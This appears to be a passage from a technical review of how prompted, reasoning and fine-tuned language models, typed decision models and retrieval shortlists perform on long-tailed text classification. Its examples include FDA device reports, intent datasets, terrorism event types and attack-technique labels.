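For a head label, the training data includes thousands of reports that people gave that label. From these, the trained model can learn how coders use the label in practice, including habits that don't follow from the definition. The prompted model has the definition and at most ten examples.

These habits could matter a good deal in device reports. Zaffar, Janjua and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for LLM-Guided and ISO 5338-Aligned Data Engineering*, explain that manufacturers' regulatory staff write most of the reports and avoid wording that might admit liability. A report may say only that "the device may have contributed to" an injury, which could fit several codes. A model trained on thousands of examples can learn which code usually goes with such a phrase, even when a careful reader could not work out the code from the report.

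The trained models with a classification head also benefited from tuned thresholds. For each label, Agarwal and colleagues chose the probability threshold that gave the best F1 on the reports from early 2024. Suppose a model gives each of ten reports a 30% probability of having a certain label, and three of them have it. With a threshold of 50%, the model assigns the label to none of them, and its F1 is zero. With a threshold of 25%, it assigns the label to all ten. Precision is then 30%, recall is 100%, and F1 is 46%, even though the model's probabilities haven't changed.

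The prompted models had no such tuning, and their prompt included the instruction to assign labels "only if you are sure about it". This instruction may have caused them to omit labels that would have raised their F1.

The models fine-tuned to write their labels didn't use thresholds. Among them, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70% on head labels and 59% on medium ones, only 2 points and 1 point above GPT-5. Most of the 6-point lead on these labels therefore depends on the classification head and its thresholds, although the results don't separate the two. The larger Llama 3.1 70B still led GPT-5 by 5 points on head labels and 4 on medium ones, so learning from many examples also seems to help.

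### What reasoning adds

Qwen3 allows the clearest comparison because each of three sizes comes in a version that reasons before answering and a version that answers directly. The table shows macro-F1 in percent, without and with reasoning.

| Model | Head | Medium | Tail | Extreme tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 60 → 62 | 48 → 52 | 42 → 48 | 24 → 33 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48 → 58 | 27 → 49 | 14 → 44 | 5 → 28 |
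| Qwen3-4B | 49 → 53 | 35 → 42 | 25 → 36 | 9 → 20 |

All three sizes gained least on head labels. For the largest model, the gain grew steadily from 2 points on head labels to 9 on the extreme tail. With reasoning, even Qwen3-4B did better on the extreme tail than any trained model, including one with 70 billion parameters.

Reasoning probably helps because the model can first list the problems in a report and then compare each one with the definitions of several similar codes. A model that answers directly has to choose each code as it writes, and it may rely more on the codes in its ten examples, which seldom include a rare one. Agarwal and colleagues did not examine the reasoning, so this is a guess. The two versions of each Qwen3 model were also trained differently, which could account for some of the gap.

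Reasoning doesn't guarantee good results on rare labels. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 15% on the extreme tail with reasoning, well below GPT-4.1 without it. Qwen3-235B did better on rare labels with reasoning, but its Jaccard score barely changed, from 49% without reasoning to 48% with it. As with GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, the improvement hardly affected the average report.

### Confidence after reasoning

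Passing low-confidence answers to a person works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by ranking each model's answers by confidence, removing the least confident ones step by step, and recording the average Jaccard score of those that remained. They then compared the result with removing answers at random and with removing the worst answers first:

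$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $A$ is the area under the curve of the Jaccard score as answers are removed. The prediction rejection rate (PRR) is 1 when the model's confidence is as useful as knowing which answers are worst, and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Models fine-tuned to write their labels had the highest median PRR, at 0.57. The median was 0.49 for prompted models without reasoning, 0.46 for models with a classification head, and 0.21 for prompted models with reasoning. With reasoning, PRR fell from 0.56 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.54 to 0.08 for Qwen3-30B. GPT-5 has no score because OpenAI does not provide its token probabilities.

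Agarwal and colleagues leave the cause open, but these confidence scores come from token probabilities, and reasoning changes what such probabilities measure. If $x$ is the report, $y$ an answer and $r$ a line of reasoning, the probability that the model ends up with $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to one code in 60% of runs and to another in the remaining 40%. Once it has settled on a code, it writes that code with a probability of 99%. The token probabilities will show 99% in every run, even though the runs disagree on the code. They measure only the second factor, so they miss the uncertainty in the first, $P(r \mid x)$.

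Two other papers draw a similar distinction. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) separates uncertainty about the answer to a question from uncertainty about the answer given a particular line of reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of how likely the model is to solve the problem, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Token probabilities seem to be a poor basis for the second estimate. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested them on science and mathematics questions and found them unreliable on tasks with many dependent steps. Many of the models put nearly all their probability on one option, so their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong.

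If this explanation is correct, running a reasoning model several times and checking whether its answers agree should reveal more of its uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues tested this only on two models without reasoning, and it worked slightly less well than token probabilities. Repeated runs may be more useful for reasoning models, but they also multiply the computation required.

Asking models to rate their confidence in each code from 0 to 1 did not help. The PRR was 0.00 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.01 for Qwen3-235B, both run without reasoning. Both models gave their codes and confidence scores in the same answer, and asking for confidence separately might work better. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that different prompting strategies did not improve the calibration of reasoning models on average.

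Qwen3-235B with reasoning had the lowest calibration error of any model in MADE (0.45), which seems to favour reasoning models. However, this measure covers only the labels that a report really has, and it equals one minus the average probability that the model gave them. A model that assigned all 1,154 labels to every report with full confidence would have an error of zero. The result shows that Qwen3-235B gave the right labels a relatively high probability, but it doesn't show that its confidence can identify wrong answers.

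A classification head scores every label, so a reviewer can also see when the model nearly assigned a code. A prompted model's list of codes doesn't show this.

### How reliable the official codes are

The official codes probably come from single annotators, and no study has measured how often two coders would agree on them. Some codes come from manufacturers, who may have an interest in how a fault is described. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between 54% and a perfect score is due to model errors rather than unreliable codes.

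Zaffar and colleagues give a rough indication of how well a large language model can code these reports. They drew 10,000 device reports from the same FDA database and kept 2,899 after removing duplicates and reports without usable codes. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to code these from a list of 1,522 codes. They discarded the reports on which Gemini and the human coder disagreed at the second level of the hierarchy, which amounted to 40% for device problems and 58% for effects on patients. They attribute the disagreements mainly to the reports' vague wording and, to a lesser extent, to human error, but some must also be Gemini's mistakes.

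They next tested gpt-oss-120b on the remaining reports, with the full code list in the prompt but no examples. This makes it a standalone classifier, unlike the prompted models in MADE. An answer counted as correct if at least one of its codes matched an official one. At the broadest level, the model was right for 59.5% of reports on device problems and 68.8% on effects on patients. At the second level, the figures were 52.3% and 55.5%. These scores are low for reports that a person and another model had coded alike. However, each prompt contained five reports, which may have lowered accuracy.

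If the official codes reflect consistent habits or errors, a trained model can learn to repeat them, as the image classifier EVA-02 probably did with ImageNet's labels. Some of the trained models' lead on head labels may come from this. That part of the lead would be useful to someone who wants to reproduce the FDA's coding, but it wouldn't mean the trained models understand the reports better.

### Other limits and newer models

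Several design choices in MADE favour either prompting or fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models read at most 512 tokens, so they may have missed the end of longer reports. But Agarwal and colleagues left out labels with fewer than five reports and all codes introduced after 2023. Prompting should have its greatest advantage on these labels, because it can work without training examples.

The results also come from a single collection of English reports. Agarwal and colleagues trained most models only once, so differences of one or two points between models could easily be due to chance.

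GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest of OpenAI's models in the comparison, and stronger ones have since appeared. Šuppa and Kopčan later tested Jev, a commercial model built for classification, in a zero-shot run. It reached a macro-F1 of just 32.9%, but without the ten similar reports that GPT-5 had. Newer general-purpose models may well have overtaken the trained Llama on common labels too, although Vals AI's test of hospital coding shows that progress on such tasks has been uneven. The FDA publishes new device reports every quarter, so researchers can test later models on reports published after those models were trained.

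## Replacing trained classifiers on 46 published test sets

MADE is a single collection of reports, so it can't show how often a prompted model could replace a trained one. In November 2026, Šuppa and Kopčan studied this question on 46 test sets from recent papers on language processing. For each one, they replaced the paper's own method of predicting labels with Jev and compared the new score with the published one.

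TypeSafe released Jev, a typed decision model, on 15 September 2026. According to *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), such a model receives a text and one or more questions, each with a list of permitted answers. It returns a probability for every answer and writes no text. The list can change with every request, so new labels need no training. Jev can choose among up to 255 options, rate a text on a scale of 2 to 10 levels, or give the probability that the answer to a question is yes.

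Šuppa and Kopčan screened 18,201 conference papers from 2024 to 2026 and picked 24 by hand. For each task, they wrote one question, taking the instructions from the paper's own prompt or annotation guidelines and quoting its label definitions. They used Jev as a standalone classifier, giving it no examples and fixing every question before running any test items.

Jev matched the paper's method on 12 of the 46 test sets, meaning it scored higher or at most 0.5 points lower on the paper's own metric. On 17 others it fell short of the method but roughly equalled or beat the paper's prompted language model, or reached 80% of the method's score if the paper had no such model. On the remaining 17 it did worse than that. In a stricter analysis that allows for chance in the choice of test items, Jev was clearly above the published score on 8 test sets and clearly below it on 30. Of the 24 papers,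 15 were chosen because they looked hard, so 12 in 46 is not an estimate of how often a prompt is enough in general.

These results probably apply to large language models, even though TypeSafe says that Jev is not one and has not published its architecture. Cloudflare's Clef, a further-trained version of the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B, fell into the same one of the three groups as Jev on 39 of the 45 test sets that both ran on. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 early papers on typed decision models and found no sign that these models are more accurate than ordinary language models when a program reads off their label probabilities.

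### Label count and the share of the published score

Jev matched the paper's method on five of the six test sets with two labels and on none of the five with over 300. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods on all five of those test sets had been trained on the paper's labels. Jev matched all eight methods without such training but only 4 of the 38 with it. If those four matches were spread at random across the 38 test sets, the five with over 300 labels would include none of them 55% of the time.

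Jev typically fell further short of the papers' methods on test sets with many possible answers. Šuppa and Kopčan divided Jev's score on each test set by that of the paper's method. The median ratio was 0.87 on test sets with at most ten possible answers and 0.61 on those with a hundred or more. Excluding the eight methods that weren't trained on the paper's labels lowers the first figure only to about 0.85, so differences in training don't explain the decline.

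The 0.61 figure is still based on a handful of test sets, three of them from the same paper. The shares also mix metrics, and 61% of a macro-F1 over 1,154 labels isn't really comparable with 61% of an accuracy over four labels.

### Relations, attack techniques and device codes

The table shows the five test sets with over 300 labels and a set of 53 arXiv topics on which Jev won. Scores are in percent. Micro-F1 pools all answers before calculating F1, so common labels count for more.

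| Test set | Labels | Questions put to Jev | Metric | Jev | Paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-WD, relations | 352 | two half-lists, then a final question | micro-F1 | 54.1 | 89.1 |
| TRAM, attack techniques | 737 | one yes-or-no question per technique | right technique ranked first | 44.0 | 77.0 |
| Procedures+, attack techniques | 737 | same | same | 45.9 | 75.7 |
| Expert, attack techniques | 737 | same | same | 54.8 | 73.1 |
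| MADE, device reports | 1,154 | yes-or-no questions, from broad codes to specific ones | macro-F1 | 32.9 | 54.0 |
| arXiv, research topics | 53 | one choice | accuracy | 79.0 | 70.2 |

In Wiki-WD, the task is to name the relation between two things in a sentence. For example, one sentence mentions "Marc Davis, a Disney animator", where the right relation between "Marc Davis" and "animator" is "occupation". Because Jev accepts at most 255 options, Šuppa and Kopčan split the 352 relations into two lists and then asked a final question, so the right relation probably had to be chosen twice. The options were relation names without definitions, whereas the trained model had learned from labelled sentences how each name applies.

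The 737 attack techniques come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that hackers use. For example, one text describes malware that sends stolen data through the channel its operators use to control it, and the right label is "Exfiltration Over C2 Channel". Jev independently answered a yes-or-no question about each technique, and a program ranked the techniques by probability. The length of the list therefore cannot have affected its answers, but Jev still ranked the right technique first for only 44.0% of the TRAM texts.

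Asking separate questions also has a drawback, because Jev never compares two similar techniques side by side. For long lists, TypeSafe recommends scoring the options separately and then making an explicit choice, but Tang and Zheng found no study that had tested this. The gap was smallest on the Expert texts, even though their labels came from a review of the trained model's top 20 suggestions, which should have favoured that model.

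On MADE, Jev started with the broadest codes and worked down, so when it rejected a broad code, it never reached the specific codes below. If it accepted a correct code 80% of the time at each of three levels, it would find only about 51% of the correct codes at the most specific level. Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which Šuppa and Kopčan name as a secondary cause.

### Topics and intents

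Jev outscored the trained model on the arXiv topics, which shows that 53 labels need not be a problem when their names are clear. However, that model was trained in a "50-shot" setting, which normally means 50 examples per label, and a model trained on the full data might have scored higher than Jev. On a similar task with only 19 research fields, Jev scored 52.9% and the paper's method 56.7%. Both scored much lower on the 19 fields than on the 53 topics, perhaps because the fields overlap more.

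Customer requests show the same pattern. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) gave Jev all the options in a single question. Jev was right 89.5% of the time on CLINC150, which has 151 options, and 79.7% of the time on Banking77, which has 77. They note that the Banking77 intents are fine-grained and partly overlap.

In one of the tests by Šuppa and Kopčan, Jev scored 0.0% on CLINC150, against 97.0% for the trained method, although Jev's most probable intent was right for 92.6% of requests. The score is the share of requests left with exactly one intent after conformal prediction, which keeps every intent whose probability reaches a threshold. The test sets the threshold so that it keeps the right intent for about 99% of a separate set of requests. Jev rounds probabilities to two decimals, which gave the right intent a probability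 of zero on 1.8% of that set. To keep the right intent 99% of the time, the method had to keep all 150 intents for every request. Microsoft-Decision-1, a similar model that does not round to two decimals, scored 84.9%.

### Rules that label names leave out

Šuppa and Kopčan assigned one main cause to each of the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short. They attributed 18 of the shortfalls to annotation rules that the label names do not state, four to a very large or opaque label set, and one to rounding. They classed the remaining 11 as having other or unclear causes.

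The main example is a set of hateful social media posts sorted into six kinds, including "Incitement to Violence". The annotators used this label for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. They gave it to 150 of the 900 test posts, but Jev gave it to only 85. A person who saw only the label's name would probably make the same mistake. Jev's macro-F1 was 41.9%, compared with 60.0% for the trained model.

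The count of 18 against four is weak evidence about large label sets, because the sample contains so few of them. Only seven of the 34 shortfalls involve a hundred or more labels. Šuppa and Kopčan attributed four of these to the label set, two to unstated rules and one to rounding. The two attributed to unstated rules, Wiki-WD (352 labels) and the Expert attack techniques (737 labels), also fit their definition of a very large label set. A test set can easily have both problems, but they assigned each one only a single main cause.

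The causes are also a matter of judgement. A language model drafted them, and one of the two researchers checked the drafts and changed 7 of the 34. Chance-corrected agreement between the drafts and the final versions was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, though seeing the drafts may have influenced the checker and raised this figure. The category of unstated rules is broad because it includes any case where the labels' meaning depends on the dataset's guidelines.

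In at least one of the 18 cases, the prompt did state an important rule. TB-Dense is a dataset for classifying how two events in a news story relate in time. Under its guidelines, annotators choose a specific relation if they are 80% confident that the writer meant readers to infer it, and "vague" otherwise. Jev's prompt quoted this rule, yet Jev scored 54.3%, compared with 68.6% for the trained model. Adjusting Jev's probabilities with one fixed correction per label, fitted on 400 examples, raised its score to 60.0%. Jev evidently did not learn from the rule's wording how often annotators reached 80% confidence in practice.

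### Adding the missing rules to the prompt

If unstated rules cause errors, stating them should help. Šuppa and Kopčan had already used a language model and labelled examples to rewrite Jev's questions. Twenty of the rewritten question sets contained a total of 65 sentences that state a rule. Adding these sentences to the original questions raised the score by an average of 2.5 points, on top of the gain from adjusting the probabilities.

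Deleting the same sentences from the rewritten questions lowered the score by 1.3 points. This drop could be due to chance, and it was not clearly larger than the drop from deleting an equal amount of other text. The complete rewritten questions raised the score by 14.4 points, so most of their benefit must come from something other than the rules.

The largest gains were on a dataset of tweets labelled as supporting, opposing or neutral towards something, where two of the three sets of added sentences raised the score by more than 9 points. On the hateful posts, the two sets of added sentences changed the score by −0.8 and +2.5 points. Stating rules therefore helped very little on the hateful posts, the dataset that best illustrates the problem, though the added sentences may not have included the rule about "Incitement to Violence".

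The test may understate the importance of unstated rules, because a language model guessed the sentences from examples and they were not the annotators' instructions. Jev may also give too little weight to definitions. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, gave it 1,200 questions with two options, each with a name and a definition, and then swapped the definitions between the two names. A model that follows the definitions should choose the same definition after the swap. Jev switched to the other definition 32.5% of the time when the names were "yes" and "no", compared with 2.1% when they were "0" and "1".

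Language models can have the same weakness. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that deleting every definition left accuracy unchanged, even though the definitions alone were enough when the labels were just A and B. The effect was at least as strong in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model that scored the same options.

A developer might therefore do better to put a rule in the label's name than in its definition. Sun and colleagues suggest neutral names, which would force the model to use the definitions. Neutral names worked with two options, but on questions with 3 to 16 options, replacing the names with letters cut the accuracy of Laya, a small open-weight model, from 56.4% to 27.8%.

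### An "Unknown" category among nine labels

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, March 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of unstated rules from that of label set size. Meher compared three fine-tuned models with six prompted ones on descriptions of 2,000 attacks from the Global Terrorism Database, which sorts attacks into nine types. An attack can have several types, and for accuracy, an answer counted as correct only if all of them were right. The table shows accuracy and, for four types, F1, all in percent, and leaves out the three weakest prompted models.

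| Model | Accuracy | Bombing | Unknown | Hijacking | Barricade incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT, fine-tuned | 79.7 | 96 | 65 | 67 | 35 |
| Confli-mBERT, fine-tuned | 75.8 | 95 | 61 | 43 | 0 |
| ConflLlama, fine-tuned | 72.9 | 91 | 49 | 50 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 65.9 | 95 | 7 | 77 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 61.0 | 87 | 3 | 55 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted | 56.5 | 91 | 9 | 50 | 24 |

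None of the six prompted models had an F1 above 17% on "Unknown", even though the label makes up 10.6% of the labels in the full test data and, with only nine types, the models had few wrong options to rule out. Meher attributes the failure to the nature of the category, which covers whatever human coders could not place elsewhere. A model cannot learn where they drew that line without labelled examples.

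The prompt did include a general rule to use "Unknown" for vague or unclear descriptions, but as with TB-Dense, stating a rule was not enough to reproduce the coders' decisions. Meher describes the test as zero-shot, but the prompt in his appendix also contains five examples, none of them labelled "Unknown". In Liu's experiments, leaving a label out of the demonstrations made small models less likely to choose it, so the examples may have further discouraged the use of "Unknown". They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because no example showed a hijacking either, yet Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the nine models on hijackings.

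Gemini also led on barricade incidents. Hijackings and barricade incidents are the two rarest types, so the result resembles the advantage of prompted models on MADE's rarest labels. It is much less certain, though, because the 2,000 events include only 8 hijackings and 12 barricade incidents.

Even the fine-tuned models learned the coders' habit only partly. On the full test data, ConfliBERT found 2,381 of 4,328 "Unknown" events. The habit may also have changed over time, since coders used the label for 3.8% of events in the training data, which covered the years before 2017, and 11.5% of events from 2017 onwards.

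### Gains from 500 labelled examples

Labelled examples can convey such habits without anyone having to put them into words. Šuppa and Kopčan gave several methods the same 500 training examples, plus further labelled examples for choosing between versions. They ran 13 comparisons on 11 of the test sets and measured how much of the gap to the paper's method each one closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{prompt-only score}}{\text{paper's score} - \text{prompt-only score}}$$

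Adjusting Jev's probabilities closed a median of 23% of the gap. Rewriting the questions as well, and training a logistic regression on Jev's answers, closed 72%. Fine-tuning a small model such as RoBERTa closed 59%, and fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA closed 97%.

None of these systems is still a standalone classifier. Even with the rewritten questions, which leave Jev's weights unchanged, a trained model makes the final choice. In 6 of the 13 comparisons, the selected prompts also included labelled examples similar to the text.

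Šuppa and Kopčan developed the rewriting method partly on the test data of eight of the comparisons, which could have inflated its results there. However, it closed the same 72% of the gap on the five comparisons they added after finalizing it. Their need to reconstruct some of the test sets is a harder problem to resolve. Apart from one result on the 19 research fields, methods trained on the 500 examples beat the published score only where the researchers had reconstructed the test set or rebuilt its inputs.

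These gains provide almost no evidence about large label sets. The 11 test sets have 2 to 19 labels, and only the one with research fields has more than nine. The rule for adding test sets excluded any with more than 40 labels. With six labels, 500 examples average 83 per label. They would average 1.4 per label across Wiki-WD's 352 relations and fewer than one across 737 attack techniques.

The logistic regression would also become much harder to train. On TB-Dense, which has six labels, it has 42 parameters, because each label needs a constant and one weight for each of Jev's six probabilities. The same design for 352 labels would need about 124,000 parameters, still fitted on 400 of the examples. On a long-tailed label set, many labels would not appear in the examples.

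## Retrieving a shortlist before the model chooses

Bhambhoria and colleagues' claim that language models are poor classifiers of long-tailed data applies to models working alone. The same models might do well if another component discarded most of the labels first. In such systems, a retriever ranks all the labels for a given text and keeps the top few, and a language model then picks from this shortlist. The retriever can be an embedding model, which turns the text and each label's description into lists of numbers and ranks the labels by how closely their lists match the text's. It can also be a small trained classifier whose highest-scoring labels form the shortlist.

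### How retrieval limits accuracy

A model that must choose from a shortlist can only be right if the right label is on it. Its overall accuracy is therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = R_k \times A_k$$

where $R_k$, the recall at $k$, is the share of texts whose right label is among the $k$ shortlisted ones, and $A_k$ is the model's accuracy on those texts.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the retriever shortlists the right label for 95% of texts with head labels but only 60% of texts with tail labels. When the right label is on the shortlist, the language model picks it 85% of the time for both groups. Accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81 on head labels and 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51 on tail labels. The whole difference comes from the retriever, and even a perfect language model would get only 60% of the tail texts right.

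*Beyond Logit Adjustment* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case, though the second step is a statistical correction and not a prompted language model. A small classifier was used to recognise 508 rare diseases from photographs of patients' faces. The right disease was among its top ten for 51.6% of the test photographs. After the correction, the top choice was right for 72.3% of those, or 37% of all test photographs.

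A longer shortlist raises $R_k$ but usually lowers $A_k$, and part of that drop comes from how $A_k$ is calculated. When Wang and colleagues extended the shortlist from 10 diseases to 50, the uncorrected classifier's $A_k$ fell from 64.0% to 45.8%, although its first choices stayed the same. The longer list only added photographs for which the classifier had ranked the correct disease between 11th and 50th, so its first choice was wrong for all of them. A lower $A_k$ therefore doesn't prove that the extra labels made the model's choices worse.

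When recall is low, a better language model helps little. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) describes such a case in product recommendation, where a model with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 671 billion.

Retrievers differ in how often they leave tail labels off the shortlist. A trained classifier tends to rank them too low. *Reading the Neighborhood* (2026), which describes a system for assigning subject terms to documents from a list of thousands, recommends a retriever that doesn't depend on label frequency. The system shortlists a few hundred terms and also looks for terms that appear word for word in the text, as rare ones often do.

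### Reranking only the hard cases

In *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* (2023), Ma, Cao and colleagues made an early case for combining a small trained model with a large language model. They tested six language models from 2022 and 2023, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on nine datasets with 4 to 168 labels. The tasks were to find and classify names, relations and events in sentences. In most settings, the language models performed worse than small models trained on a few examples per label. They did better only when there were very few labels and very few examples, and they fell further behind as the number of labels grew.

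On three of the datasets, Ma and colleagues then ran the small model first. If its highest label probability was below a threshold, they passed its top three labels and the option "none" to a language model as a multiple-choice question. With InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, this raised F1 by 2.4 points on average. That gain is measured over all items, though the language model received at most a tenth of them. On those items, GPT-4 raised F1 by 9 to 27 points, while InstructGPT's effect ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 20.

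Shortening the list of labels accounted for little of the overall gain. When GPT-4 chose from the full label set for the hard items, F1 was 0.1 to 1.1 points lower than with the shortlist, which is less than the variation between runs. However, these differences are averages over all items, so the shortlist may still have helped a good deal on the few items sent to GPT-4.

When GPT-4 also answered the easy items, F1 fell from 62.4% to 12.5% on names, from 73.8% to 59.9% on relations and from 66.5% to 5.4% on events. Most easy items have no label, and in the event data these outnumber the others 38 to 1. The small models learned to recognise them, but the language models tended to label them anyway. The trained filter therefore helped mainly by deciding which items needed no label. Prompted models had similar trouble with the "Unknown" category in Meher's test.

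### Showing the model only similar examples

Milios and colleagues narrowed the label set indirectly, by choosing which demonstrations to include. A prompt with the 20 most similar messages showed at most 20 of Banking77's 77 intents. The table shows accuracy in percent when the retriever could draw on ten messages per intent. HWU64 is a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, labeled with 64 intents.

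| System | Banking77 | HWU64 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the label of the most similar message | 85.4 | 75.5 | 84.8 |
| OPT 13B with 20 demonstrations | 85.7 | 83.6 | 89.2 |
| LLaMA 2 7B with 20 demonstrations | 89.5 | 87.8 | 95.2 |
| LLaMA 2 70B with 20 demonstrations | 90.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the same messages | 88.4 | 86.9 | 95.1 |

Both LLaMA 2 models beat the fine-tuned model on all three datasets without being trained on the task. They date from 2023, and LLaMA 2 7B is the same size as many of the models that did badly with long lists of demonstrations.

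On Banking77, OPT 13B was barely more accurate than the retriever alone. The most similar message came last in the prompt, and when Milios and colleagues put it first, OPT's accuracy fell to 73.6%. Much of the model's original score may therefore have come from repeating the last label in the prompt. LLaMA 65B lost only 2.6 points from the same change.

Three further experiments, on HWU64 and the emotion dataset GoEmotions, tested how the models used the demonstrations. One replaced the retrieved messages with less similar ones that had the same labels. This lowered accuracy on HWU64, so the demonstrations must have given the model more than a shortlist of intents. It made almost no difference on GoEmotions.

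Another experiment renamed the labels "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. Accuracy fell on both datasets, especially on GoEmotions, where the models evidently relied on the meaning of words such as "gratitude". On HWU64 they could still learn the task from the demonstrations. Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations did the most harm on the intent data, and the harm grew with the number of demonstrations. These results fit the idea that models copy labels from similar messages. They apply to short prompts, since choosing similar demonstrations helps less once a prompt has room for a thousand or more.

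GoEmotions also shows that a retriever can miss a very common label. "Neutral" was among the three most frequent labels in the retrieved examples for only 9% of the 1,605 test comments with that label. Deleting every neutral example from the retriever's pool left macro-F1 at about 29%. A neutral comment can be about anything, so the comments most similar to it may express any emotion.

### The same model with a full list and a shortlist

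The most direct test is to give the same model the full list of labels and then a shortlist. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) did this in *From Confusion to Clarity*, using Qwen3-32B to assign types of legal provision (LEDGAR), research areas (Web of Science) and product categories from the online shop Flipkart. The table shows macro-F1 in percent.

| Dataset | Labels | Full list | 10 retrieved labels | With confusable labels added | With rules added too | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
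|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEDGAR | 100 | 57.1 | 54.3 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 78.1 |
| Web of Science | 134 | 56.6 | 53.4 | 53.6 | 57.7 | 80.4 |
| Flipkart | 351 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 74.2 | 76.7 | 81.7 |

The plain shortlist made the model worse on two datasets and barely better on the third. On Flipkart, the right category was missing from the shortlist for 14% of products. The model chose wrongly for 15.5% of the remaining products, so its accuracy was 0.86 × 0.845 = 0.73.

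Gupta and colleagues then ran this system on the training data and recorded which labels it confused. For each retrieved label, they added the one the system most often confused with it, so the average Flipkart shortlist grew from 10 categories to 18. The shortlist now included the right category for 98.1% of products, but the model chose the wrong one for 21.9% of these, so overall accuracy was 0.77.

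Finally, they used a language model to write rules, based on the mistakes, for telling confusable labels apart. A rule can describe, for example, how a particular shop separates "Women's Western Wear" from "Women's Ethnic Wear". The rules cut wrong choices to 17.1% and raised accuracy to 0.81. Across the three datasets, they added 0.6 to 4.1 points of macro-F1, similar to the gain Šuppa and Kopčan got by adding rules to Jev's questions.

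The fine-tuned RoBERTa, a far smaller model, still beat the shortlist system on all three datasets, by about 20 points on LEDGAR and Web of Science. Its lead depended on having plenty of training examples. With a tenth of the Flipkart training data, or about three products per category, RoBERTa scored 31.8% and the shortlist system 70.2%. This is encouraging for using shortlists on tail labels, which may have this few examples even in a large dataset.

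### A shortlist without labelled examples

Wu, Wang and colleagues built a similar system that needs no labelled data (*Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, October 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol reads the label names and writes a definition and keywords for each label, along with rules for separating labels that are easy to confuse. For each new text, a retriever selects 15 labels by comparing the text with the definitions and keywords. It then selects up to five rules that concern those labels, and a small language model chooses among the 15.

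The table shows accuracy on Banking77 in percent. Prompt lengths are averages over Banking77, CLINC150 and a 143-label version of Web of Science.

| Contents of the prompt | Tokens | Qwen3.5-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All label names | 900 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| All names with descriptions | 2,700 | 73.0 | 65.9 |
| 15 names with definitions | 1,000 | 77.1 | 67.8 |
| 15 names with definitions, and up to five rules | 1,400 | 77.5 | 73.4 |

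The complete system gained about 9 points over the plain list with Qwen and 12 with Ministral. The rules made very little difference to Qwen but accounted for nearly half of Ministral's gain. On the other two benchmarks, Qwen also did better with this system than with any other method tested, including the full list. So did Ministral on Web of Science, but on CLINC150 it was slightly more accurate with retrieved demonstrations.

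Retrieval caused few of the remaining errors. The shortlist contained the right label for 97.2% of Banking77 messages, 97.5% of CLINC150 requests and 95.9% of the scientific abstracts. Qwen got 22.5% of the Banking77 messages wrong, and missing labels account for at most 2.8 percentage points of that. For the other errors, Qwen picked the wrong intent from a list of 15 that included the right one.

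A stronger model can do without the shortlist. On Banking77, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 8.6 points higher on its own than Qwen did with GPT-5.6's definitions and rules. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4.11 per thousand messages, while Qwen cost $0.06 per thousand plus a one-time $3.40 to write the definitions, keywords and rules.

### Fewer distractors or a shorter prompt

A shortlist both removes distractors and shortens the prompt, so we can't tell from a gain in accuracy whether the distractors or the prompt's length had been causing errors. The retriever's ranking also adds information, especially if the retriever was trained on labelled examples.

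Some of Wu and colleagues' comparisons come close to separating these effects. Replacing the full list of label names with 15 names and their definitions left the prompt about the same length, yet Qwen gained 8.3 points and Ministral 6.6. A shorter prompt can't explain those gains, but the definitions might. When both prompts included descriptions or definitions, cutting the list to 15 labels gained Qwen 4.1 points and Ministral 1.9. However, this cut also removed more than half of the tokens, and the two sets of descriptions came from different methods.

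The results of Gupta and colleagues suggest that prompt length matters little at this scale. Adding confusable labels and rules to the shortlist lengthened the average prompt from 1,344 tokens to 7,139 on Flipkart and from 1,189 to 9,248 on LEDGAR, but macro-F1 rose by 10.0 and 4.6 points, respectively. The added text may have helped enough to outweigh some harm from length.

The plain shortlist may have failed on two datasets because it removed the wrong distractors. A retriever that ranks labels by similarity discards the implausible ones, which a capable model would seldom have chosen anyway, and keeps the plausible ones. GPT-4o's errors on photographs also seemed to come from a few strong distractors per image, and a similarity-based shortlist would probably have kept most of those distractors.

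None of these studies tried padding the shortlist prompt with neutral text until it was as long as the full-list prompt, which would be a clearer test of whether prompt length matters. If accuracy stayed the same after padding, any advantage over the full list would have to come from something other than length.

### Systems for thousands of labels

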